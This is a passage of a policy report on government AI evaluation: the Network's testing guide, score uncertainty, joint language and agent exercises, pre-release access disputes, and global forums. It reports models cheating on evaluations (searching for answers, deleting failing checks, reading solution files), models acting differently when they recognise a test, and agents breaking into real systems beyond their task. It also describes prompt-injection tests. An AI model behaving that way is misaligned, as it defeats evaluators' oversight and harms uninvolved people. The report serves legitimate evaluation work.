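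The guide also suggests using several LLM judges and measuring how often they agree. This is useful but can't replace the human sample, because two LLMs may both misjudge an answer because of its confident tone.

Models can also get high scores by cheating. They have searched for a benchmark's answers online, removed the checks that their code was failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. To prevent or detect this, evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, run the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and use another LLM to search the logs for signs of cheating. A person also needs to check that LLM's findings.

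Cutting off internet access makes a hacking test less realistic, because real attackers are online. But with access, a model that cheats on the test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. The UN's scientific panel concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had been trying to cheat on an evaluation.

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and of the problems in testing, this one has the least satisfactory answer. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect an evaluation. Evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect the result. But a model can also react to signs of a test without mentioning them, and measuring this unspoken awareness is still a research problem. Even careful evaluators can therefore warn a minister about the problem but can't say how large it is.

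### How much can 50 questions show?

The Network recommends reporting how uncertain each score is. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters to governments. Two institutes each test a different model's hacking ability on 50 questions. The first model answers 60% correctly and the second answers 70%. A newspaper would probably report that the second model is better at hacking.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the institute drew new sets of similar questions. For a proportion p and n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The first model's standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. The second model's is √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, or 6.5 points.

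A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the two sets of questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors: √(0.069² + 0.065²) = 0.095, or 9.5 points. The table compares this test with a larger one that gives the same percentages.

| | 50 questions each | 800 questions each |
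|---|---|---|
| First model's score and 95% interval | 60% (46% to 74%) | 60% (57% to 63%) |
| Second model's score and 95% interval | 70% (57% to 83%) | 70% (67% to 73%) |
| Standard error of the difference | 9.5 points | 2.4 points |
| The 10-point gap in standard errors | About 1 | About 4 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −9 to 29 points | 5 to 15 points |

With 50 questions each, the gap is about one standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large nearly three times in ten, so the institutes can't tell which model is better. Using 16 times as many questions, or 800 each, cuts the standard error to a quarter. The same gap is then about four standard errors, and luck would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

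The difference could decide whether a company may release a model. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 65%. Based on the 50-question test, only the second model would need them. But even if the true success rates are exactly 60% and 70%, each model would have more than a one in five chance of scoring on the other side of that threshold if the institutes repeated the test.

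Evaluators can use a power analysis to work out beforehand how many questions they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between scores of 60% and 70%, these institutes would need about 350 final questions each. If the final set is 20–30% of the benchmark, the whole benchmark would need roughly 1,200 to 1,750 questions. An evaluator with a smaller benchmark may do better to use fewer questions for tuning.

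*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives a similar example. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not mean that the rival is better. ISED is right about those two models, but a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap. If two models scored 60% and 70% on 200 questions each, their intervals would overlap, yet the gap would be 2.1 standard errors, which most statisticians would count as real. The institutes should calculate the interval for the gap itself.

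They could also learn more from the same number of questions by giving both models the same set. Suppose that on 50 shared questions, both models get 28 right and both fail 13, while the second alone gets 7 right and the first alone gets 2 right. The scores are still 60% and 70%, but neither model can benefit from an easier set, and the gap rises from about 1 standard error to 1.7. That still isn't conclusive, but sharing questions requires only agreement on which ones to use.

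More advanced methods also account for how hard each question is. NIST demonstrated one on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST adds that the method shows which questions are hard, and so what the benchmark really tests.

A standard error reflects only some of the ways a test can go wrong. If the first institute wrote a bad prompt, or the second used the generous judge described above, the result could have a small standard error with 800 questions and still be wrong.

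### The American draft behind the guide

Much of the Network's guide comes from NIST AI 800-2, an American draft that CAISI released on 30 January 2026 for comment until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The guide follows the first two parts in order. It takes its three principles for designing a protocol (comparability, realism and cost control) from the draft, and refers evaluators to the draft for more detail at almost every step.

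NIST wrote in February that the Network's early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and the guide supports this. However, the three-way split of questions comes from the UK's institute, and the guide refers several times to a testing kit from Singapore.

CAISI based its draft on its experience of testing models with leading American AI organisations. Some of the advice may therefore have passed from companies to the American government and then to the Network, much as the Seoul commitments drew on three developers' frameworks. A small institute in another country benefits from tests it could not have run itself.

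A weakness of this arrangement is that the guide relies for details on a text the other nine members don't control. In July it still cited the January draft. If CAISI changes a definition in the final version, the Network will have to adopt the change or explain the difference. National influence is a smaller worry for this guide, because a standard error is the same in every country. It would matter more in guidance on which risks to test for.

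### What the guide leaves out

The Network's guide leaves out how to interpret results, which the third part of the American draft covers. An institute can therefore follow the guide perfectly, report that a model scored 70% on a hacking benchmark, and still not know whether 70% is dangerous. That depends on how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves and how much harm a society will accept. Governments were supposed to start answering this question with the thresholds they discussed in Seoul, but they have not done so.

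Agents are the most urgent omission, because agents carried out the Medicare portal and Hugging Face break-ins. An agent's score depends on its tools, its software and how many steps it may take, and one early mistake can ruin the steps that follow. Testing an agent can also do damage. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for frontier models to be kept off outside networks at first and for an international body to oversee containment standards (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The Network's advice on sandboxes is mainly about stopping models from cheating, which is a lower standard than stopping them from attacking someone.

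The guide also excludes red-team tests of a model's safeguards. Most safety frameworks allow a developer to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are strong enough. A developer can learn from a capability test that it needs safeguards, but not whether they work.

Human uplift studies compare people who use a model with people who have only internet search or some other ordinary tool. For biological weapons, these studies measure something close to what governments want to know. A model could score 95% on questions about viruses and be of little use to a novice who can't handle the laboratory work, while a model that scored much lower could still help a great deal by spotting the novice's mistakes.

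Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They are relevant to cases like the Medicare breach, where nobody had asked the agent to break in, but the science behind them is weak. In a report described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's institute criticised many tests for scheming, meaning secret misbehaviour by a model, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses.

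The February list called for evaluations that consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each, but the July guide doesn't explain how to do this. An evaluator in Kenya who followed the guide could test a model only in English and miss a safeguard that fails in Swahili.

The Network's focus on automated tests is defensible because ten governments could agree on them fairly quickly, new evaluators need something to start with, and many of the practices also apply to agents. For example, keeping the questions used for tuning separate from those used in the final test is just as important for an agent as for a quiz. After the July meeting in Seoul, members planned further guidance, particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But a minister who hears that a model was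 tested according to international best practice may assume that somebody has checked what the guide leaves out.

### The members' papers on open questions

Individual members have written about some of the questions the Network left open in February. These papers carry less authority than the joint guide, but they deal with harder problems.

The first is how to test a whole AI system, including the model, its tools, its filters and the data it can reach. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that invents a refund policy. A more autonomous version could pay the wrong refund, or claim to have paid one when it hadn't. A general benchmark would probably miss these mistakes because they depend on the company's rules and the system's permissions.

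The Singaporean institute recommends testing a system through the same interface as its users, with realistic copies of its tools, in an environment where it can't affect live services. Evaluators should assess both the result and how the system reached it. If the system follows a fixed procedure, they can check each step in order. An open-ended agent may reach the right result by another route, so it makes more sense to check, for instance, whether it updated the correct file. Evaluators should also compare what the agent did with what it claimed to have done.

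These tests have no universal pass mark. The institute suggests listing the failures that would be unacceptable however rarely they happened, and comparing everything else with an earlier version of the system or with a person doing the same job. The Medicare agent would have failed if the list had included breaking into a website.

The institute acknowledges that this approach makes tests more realistic but harder to compare. Evaluators can infer little about a French hospital's chatbot from a result for a Singaporean bank's. The Network wants both realism and comparability, but evaluators will often have to give up some of one to get the other.

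In Canada's paper on disclosure, ISED says evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, including the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any relationship with the developer. They should withhold datasets with dangerous content, such as questions about making weapons; methods of getting round safeguards; and enough of the test questions to keep developers from training on them. Evaluators could share more with trusted institutes than with the public, and could show developers the flaws they need to fix.

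This gives governments a starting point for the public repository of "non-sensitive" findings that the Paris Call promised without defining the term. But withholding most of the questions makes it hard for outsiders to repeat a test, so the public has to trust whoever holds them. ISED suggests that institutes in the Network are well placed to hold them.

Trust between the institutes is also limited. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Both institutes have leading AI companies in their jurisdictions, which gives them more to share than most members and more reason to be careful.

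France's paper is about what evaluators should do when they can't afford every test. It comes from INESIA, an institute that opened on 31 January 2025 and combines four French bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the testing laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). As AISI summarises it, evaluators should first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. If every result would lead to the same decision, they can skip the test and save the money. Otherwise, they should start with a light test and go deeper if they find something.

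European officials have been working on the same problem because the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks. *New paper in Science* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes research with the EU's AI Office on how to get useful information without an excessive burden. A separate report from the Centre recommends testing in tiers and reserving the most rigorous and costly evaluations for some models.

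Starting with quick tests makes sense for an institute with a few dozen staff, but they are better for finding a danger than for ruling one out. Suppose a model gets ten attempts to break into a practice network and fails every time. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. If the institute also used a poor prompt, the real success rate could be even higher. An evaluator who stops after a quick test should therefore report how capable the model could be and still get the same result.

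## What do governments learn by testing models together?

The Network ran three joint testing exercises before it wrote its best-practice guide. The American, British and Singaporean institutes published the first in November 2024, a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Two larger exercises followed in 2025, one on how models behave in different languages and one on agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each institute's role in all three, found no later exercise.

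The institutes wanted to improve their methods more than to grade particular models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-part exercise on agents.

| | Languages | Agents: fraud and data leaks | Agents: hacking |
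|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | Singapore | UK |
| Institutes | Nine | Nine | Three ran the tests; three more helped analyse them |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model, unnamed | Two open-weight models, unnamed |
| Languages compared | Ten | Nine | None |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 hacking puzzles |
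| Main scores | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed, on average | One model solved over half of the easier puzzles; both did very badly on the harder ones |

### What the exercises showed about models

In the language exercise, Singapore's institute tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in nine other languages as in English: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, and some were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were relevant and avoided enabling harm.

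Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin, but every language scored within about 10–15% of English. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

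The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 points in one category. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them would learn more from that comparison than from the average across ten languages. But Vij and colleagues didn't name the models, so the ministry couldn't tell which one to buy.

The jailbreak might work less well in an ordinary product than it did in this test. Developers normally give a model its standing instructions separately from the user's message, but the institutes combined the two in one block of text. That made it less clear which instructions should take priority.

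In the fraud and leaks test, agents had tools such as email and file access and were given three kinds of task. In the first, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In the second, the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The third involved no attacker. For example, a user asked the agent to post some messages from a file, and one of them contained a password.

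The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These scores are well below the 85% in the language exercise, and Seah and colleagues think they may indicate that agents are harder to make safe. That is plausible, but the two scores measure different things, because an agent could fail a harmless task if it couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so a low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is unsafe.

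Some passes also overstated how well agents resisted attacks. Agents sometimes failed to recognise a hidden instruction and copied it as ordinary text. They caused no harm and passed, but a better-written attack might have worked.

The gap between the two models is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between languages is less certain. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points on either side. Across both models, the score was about 40% in English and roughly 35% for all languages together, and only the larger model did better in English.

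### What they showed about testing

The language exercise used both an LLM judge and human markers, so the institutes could check the LLM's judgments against the humans'. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when a model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The LLM judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human marker thought so much detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

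If all the disagreements in Japanese had been in the same direction, they would have moved the score by 19 points, more than the gap between English and any other language. An institute that relied on the LLM judge alone could end up ranking languages by how well the judge works in them.

Judging agents was harder. The better of two LLM judges disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human markers. When one agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the judges classified the task as harmless.

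Human markers didn't always agree with one another either. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some markers might consider this a leak, while others might consider it normal medical practice. The institutes recommend deciding how to mark such cases before the test begins, because afterwards the scores already reflect each marker's view.

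The right answer can also depend on the country. One prompt in the Cantonese test was meant to show whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian markers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. In Britain, copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and Eliot's runs until the end of 2035, so British and Canadian institutes could correctly mark the same answer differently.

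The hacking test was the most systematic attempt to learn which details of a test matter. The British, European and Australian institutes first ran the same baseline test, then changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) highlights the EU's role. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The table combines the hacking test's findings with those on human and automated marking.

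| What the institutes varied | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Both models did much worse on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level puzzles, than on Intercode, which has 79 easier ones | Largest in the hacking test |
| Marking by people or an LLM | They disagreed on up to 18.9% of chat answers and 41% of agent tasks | Potentially large |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | One hacking model got worse at high settings; the other didn't, and Korea found no clear effect on fraud and leaks | Depends on the model |
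| Extra instructions to reason | No significant change | Small in this test |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant change | Small in this test |
| Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) | Almost no extra puzzles solved | Small in this test |

In the hacking test, some differences in method changed the results a great deal and others hardly at all, and Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by how many had little effect. Forum statements often reduce the lessons of joint testing to the claim that small differences in method change results, but this test supports only a narrower version. Institutes therefore have to agree on a procedure before they compare findings, but they can concentrate on the choices that affect results most.

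A model's score can depend heavily on how institutes count repeated attempts. The agents tried each puzzle ten times, and on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Suppose one institute counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds, and another only if every attempt does. The first would count all 45 as solved and the second none, so their scores would differ by 57 percentage points for the same model and identical records. A journalist comparing the two scores would probably conclude that the model had become much better or worse at hacking.

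Testing together also helped the institutes avoid wrongly concluding that the Cybench test had cut one model off too early. The model had used up its whole text budget on about 81% of the puzzles it failed, but doubling the budget barely helped, so it had probably been working unproductively.

The settings that had small effects may matter more in future tests. Both models scored so low on Cybench that a worse setup could hardly lower their scores, and a more capable model might make better use of a larger budget or extra instructions. Removing a tool may also have had little effect because the two main tools could do much of the same work. An institute testing a new frontier model should still check these settings, even though they had little effect on two weaker models in 2025.

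The testing was only partly joint. In the language exercise and the fraud and leaks test, Singapore ran the main tests, while the other institutes mostly translated, marked and interpreted. Australia and Japan repeated the language test in Mandarin and Japanese, and France and Korea tried variations on the agent test. This division of work used scarce staff efficiently and kept the procedure consistent, but the exercises therefore provide little evidence on whether nine institutes working separately would get the same score. A future exercise could test this by giving each institute the same model and written instructions, then comparing the results.

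### Who gets to test the newest models?

The joint exercises mostly avoided one of the main practical problems in testing frontier AI, getting access to the model. Five of the six models in the main 2025 tests, counting two per test, had open weights. Only the larger agent in the fraud and leaks test was closed.

 

An institute can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. The most capable models are mostly closed, and an institute can test one before release only if the developer agrees.

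Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. That goodwill began to look less reliable in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

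On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the story to two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official. The official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

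A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House didn't immediately reply, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said publicly only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Google makes Gemini, and Narayan didn't name all the models, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI had the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies the reported request concerned.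 The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Mint's account suggests it did, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation. The official's claim about "every" new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American officials had reviewed Astra first.

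Washington had a reasonable argument for going first, since any flaws a model can find in government computers should be fixed before more people get access to it. A review lasting a few days would also do Britain little harm. But if the review ended on the day of release, AISI would get no more warning than a customer. American companies would also lose AISI's tests of unreleased models, which have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

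In late October the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which was already the best-funded body of its kind. The money will pay for staff and computing power, but it can't buy access to a model that a developer or the White House decides to withhold. Narayan said he was confident about access, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

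### When a test reaches the real world

An institute that gets access to a powerful agent also takes on the risk of running it. In summer 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. Narayan told The Indian Express that these actions failed and that AISI quickly caught and stopped them.

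AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidering how it designed the tests and their computer environments. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these precautions so that others doing similar work can use them. Later that month, AISI published an analysis of why one of the models had behaved as it did.

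The fraud and leaks exercise avoided this danger by giving agents imitation tools, so that a bank transfer, for example, moved no money. But the imitations were sometimes crude. A fake search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept ordinary GitHub searches, and a few agents remarked that they seemed to be in a simulation. AISI's hacking test was more realistic, but it put real people at some risk.

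Monitoring agents as they run partly resolves this trade-off, since testers can stop an agent that strays from its task. But it takes a lot of staff time. Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An institute with two dozen staff might not be able to make the same changes, and would do better to keep its agents off the internet.

AISI's openness is still valuable because other institutes can learn from the failure without repeating it. The incident also gives the Network's members a strong reason to put protecting outsiders first in their planned guidance on agents.

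### Two countries or ten?

Some lessons are too sensitive for ten governments to share, so institutes also work in pairs. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership they first announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities, new risks and testing methods, and work on compatible security standards.

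The clearest advantage of such a partnership is secrecy. Britain and Canada can send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, but six of the Network's ten members are outside it. A detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into hospital computers could help an attacker, so AISI is more likely to give it to Canada through a secure channel than to publish it in a joint report. The Network did not attach scores to model names even for two models that anyone could download.

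Partnerships between two countries should also be faster, but the evidence is mixed. The Network published two large exercises in the first seven months of 2025. More than two years after their first agreement, Britain and Canada were still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Involving fewer governments helps only if they give their staff time to do the work.

Two institutes can study one problem in more depth than a larger group. In the 2025 exercise, the larger group found that agents had trouble protecting sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart then jointly tested for data leaks in ordinary use. They could do this without persuading the other eight members to make it their priority.

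The larger group is better at work that needs variety. Britain and Canada would have struggled to find enough qualified markers for Japanese, Korean and Swahili. They also might never have noticed that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers tend to avoid refusing bluntly, so a marker who looked only for the equivalent of "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals in those languages.

Neither arrangement guarantees access to models. If a developer lets AISI test a model on condition that AISI doesn't share that access, Canada can learn what AISI found but can't check it, so it would depend on knowing exactly how AISI ran the test. That is a good reason for the Network to keep working on common procedures, even if its members exchange their most important results in private.

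## How do states outside the leading group take part?

Nine countries and the European Union compare testing methods as members of the Network. Even counting every EU country as a member, 158 of the UN's 193 member states are outside it, including China, India and Brazil. They have to learn about frontier AI in other ways, such as attending UN meetings, joining regional groups, hosting a summit or reading what others publish.

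### Who is missing from which forum

The counts below for the Hiroshima Friends Group, the New Delhi declaration and the UN Dialogue come from CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

| Forum | Who takes part | UN members outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | 9 countries and the EU | 158, counting all EU countries as inside |
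| International AI Safety Report's advisory panel | Nominees from 29 countries and three international bodies | 164 have no nominee of their own |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | 29 founding countries | 164 |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | 66 countries and regions | About 127 |
| New Delhi declaration | 89 countries and organisations | Roughly 105 |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries | 30 |

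The Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. The countries outside it have different needs. Many have almost nobody who can test a model, so they would need training before membership was much use to them. India has engineers, universities and a safety institute, but no frontier developer, so it mainly lacks early access to models. China has frontier developers and its own testers, but it misses the results that Network members share privately.

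### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, in the same resolution that set up the UN's scientific panel. It is the first forum with an Assembly mandate where all governments can discuss AI governance, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Its first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while CADE reports more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers.

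The agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. A United Nations transcript shows that at least one thematic session began with a discussion, followed by remarks from states and other participants who had signed up in advance. Governments had to propose ministers or other high-level representatives as speakers, so an official who tests AI models would probably not have been able to speak. The format is useful for learning what governments want to say publicly, but poorly suited to teaching anyone how to test a model.

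The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The main result was an 18-page summary published on 8 September by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw agreement emerging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces: that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as get access; that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who benefits; that human rights need protection, particularly for children; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

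Few delegates would have objected to any of this. Governments didn't negotiate the text, and the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities in time for a UN review of digital policy that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the Assembly has so far mandated only this one further session, although the scientific panel has a three-year term. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel could still be writing reports after the forum meant to discuss them has ended.

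### What governments asked for

Before the Geneva session, the organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first, according to a UN announcement carried by IT-Online. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

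The ranking doesn't show that governments care less about safety than everyone else does. A ministry with nobody who can test a model may want capacity in order to make AI safer. But capacity building can also mean data centres and training for local companies, and a government has reason to want the investment and jobs these bring, whatever it thinks about risk. The two meanings call for very different help, and a ranking can't show which one a government wants.

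Some evidence suggests that many governments need the first kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an expert group of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based forum, uses public information to assess how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI. The group found most of the countries relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, checking compliance and holding people accountable. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

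Experts at a series of regional workshops argued that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*). This seems too strong, since most countries regulate aircraft and medicines they don't make. But those regulators have trained inspectors, or can rely on approvals from countries that do, while frontier AI has few inspectors and no equivalent approval.

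Most governments probably want to learn how to test a product in their own languages, what to demand in a contract with a developer, and who should receive a report when an agent breaks into a public website. This knowledge would be more useful to them than knowing how to set a threshold for a model that only a few companies could build, and it would both build capacity and improve safety.

The governments' statements in Geneva support the same conclusion. EJIL: Talk! found that the one theme likely to produce commitments was universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access. Human rights were more divisive. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. Japan's omission shows that the split is not simply between rich and poor countries.

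Access without testing is risky. A health ministry that gets a capable model before it has anyone to test the model may only find out from patients that it gives bad advice in the local language. With the wording "capacity, not access alone", the co-chairs at least acknowledge the difference between having a model and being able to check it.

### Regional groups, friends and hosts

Kenya takes part most directly, because it belongs to the Network. Kenyans helped analyse the results of the hacking test, and the language exercise needed people who could judge answers in Swahili. In return, Kenya learns how better-funded institutes design tests and where their methods fail. Its neighbours benefit only if Kenya passes this on, and the Network's public plans include no staff or money for it to do so.

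A regional group could teach countries outside the Network what its members know about testing. In 2025 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to set up its own AI safety network. Singapore, the only ASEAN country in the Network, has already led joint exercises and has its own testing package. If Singapore's testers train their neighbours, those countries could learn most of what the Network's members know about routine testing. They will learn much less if the regional network mainly holds meetings of ministers.

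The Hiroshima Friends Group is a larger, looser group that Japan launched in May 2024 for countries that support the G7's Hiroshima process. Joining is voluntary. A parallel Partners' Community has 38 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the World Bank. Members of the Friends Group have met twice in Tokyo. The first meeting, in February 2025, included a lecture by a University of Tokyo professor and visits to the technology company NEC and a national research institute. At the second, in March 2026, the group announced an Action Plan 2026, according to CAIDP, an American policy group that is one of the partners.

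Through the Friends Group, countries mostly get to know the G7's code of conduct and the people who promote it. They can also read companies' reports on how they follow the code, but so can anyone else. Seven of the 17 organisations that reported in the first wave were Japanese companies, and none was African or Latin American. A government that joins can therefore learn how NEC or Microsoft describes its risk management, but not how a local bank using their models manages its risks. The group's link to the G7 may also be weakening. Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their texts at Évian in June 2026.

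Another route opened in July 2026, when the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo and senior executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Presidents on the commission can ask the head of Nvidia about chips. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so its members are unlikely to spend much time on model evaluation.

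India took part by hosting a summit in New Delhi, which it used to move the discussion towards AI in health, farming and education. Its government set up working groups before the summit and published their work, so countries that did not attend can still use it. DFRLab considers the emphasis on social benefits a useful corrective to debates about existential risk and corporate competition. But it points out that the New Delhi declaration did not mention the UN's Dialogue or scientific panel, although both were already under way.

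A host controls the agenda for about a year before the next one takes over. A country with India's engineers would probably gain more in the long run from a seat in the Network than from hosting. Its institute could run tests itself. It would also bring languages and users that the current members lack, and the Network would lose little by inviting it.

### China's own forums

China signed the summit declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not those in Seoul. It has also built its own forums, where it sets the agenda. The largest is the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which in July 2026 drew the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand as well as the UN secretary-general. The chair's statement (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026) emphasizes capacity building and open-source models, and calls for countries of the Global South to benefit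 equally from AI.

China presented itself as a partner that would help countries build their own capability, in contrast to an exclusive club. Such help is close to what governments ranked first in the UN consultation.

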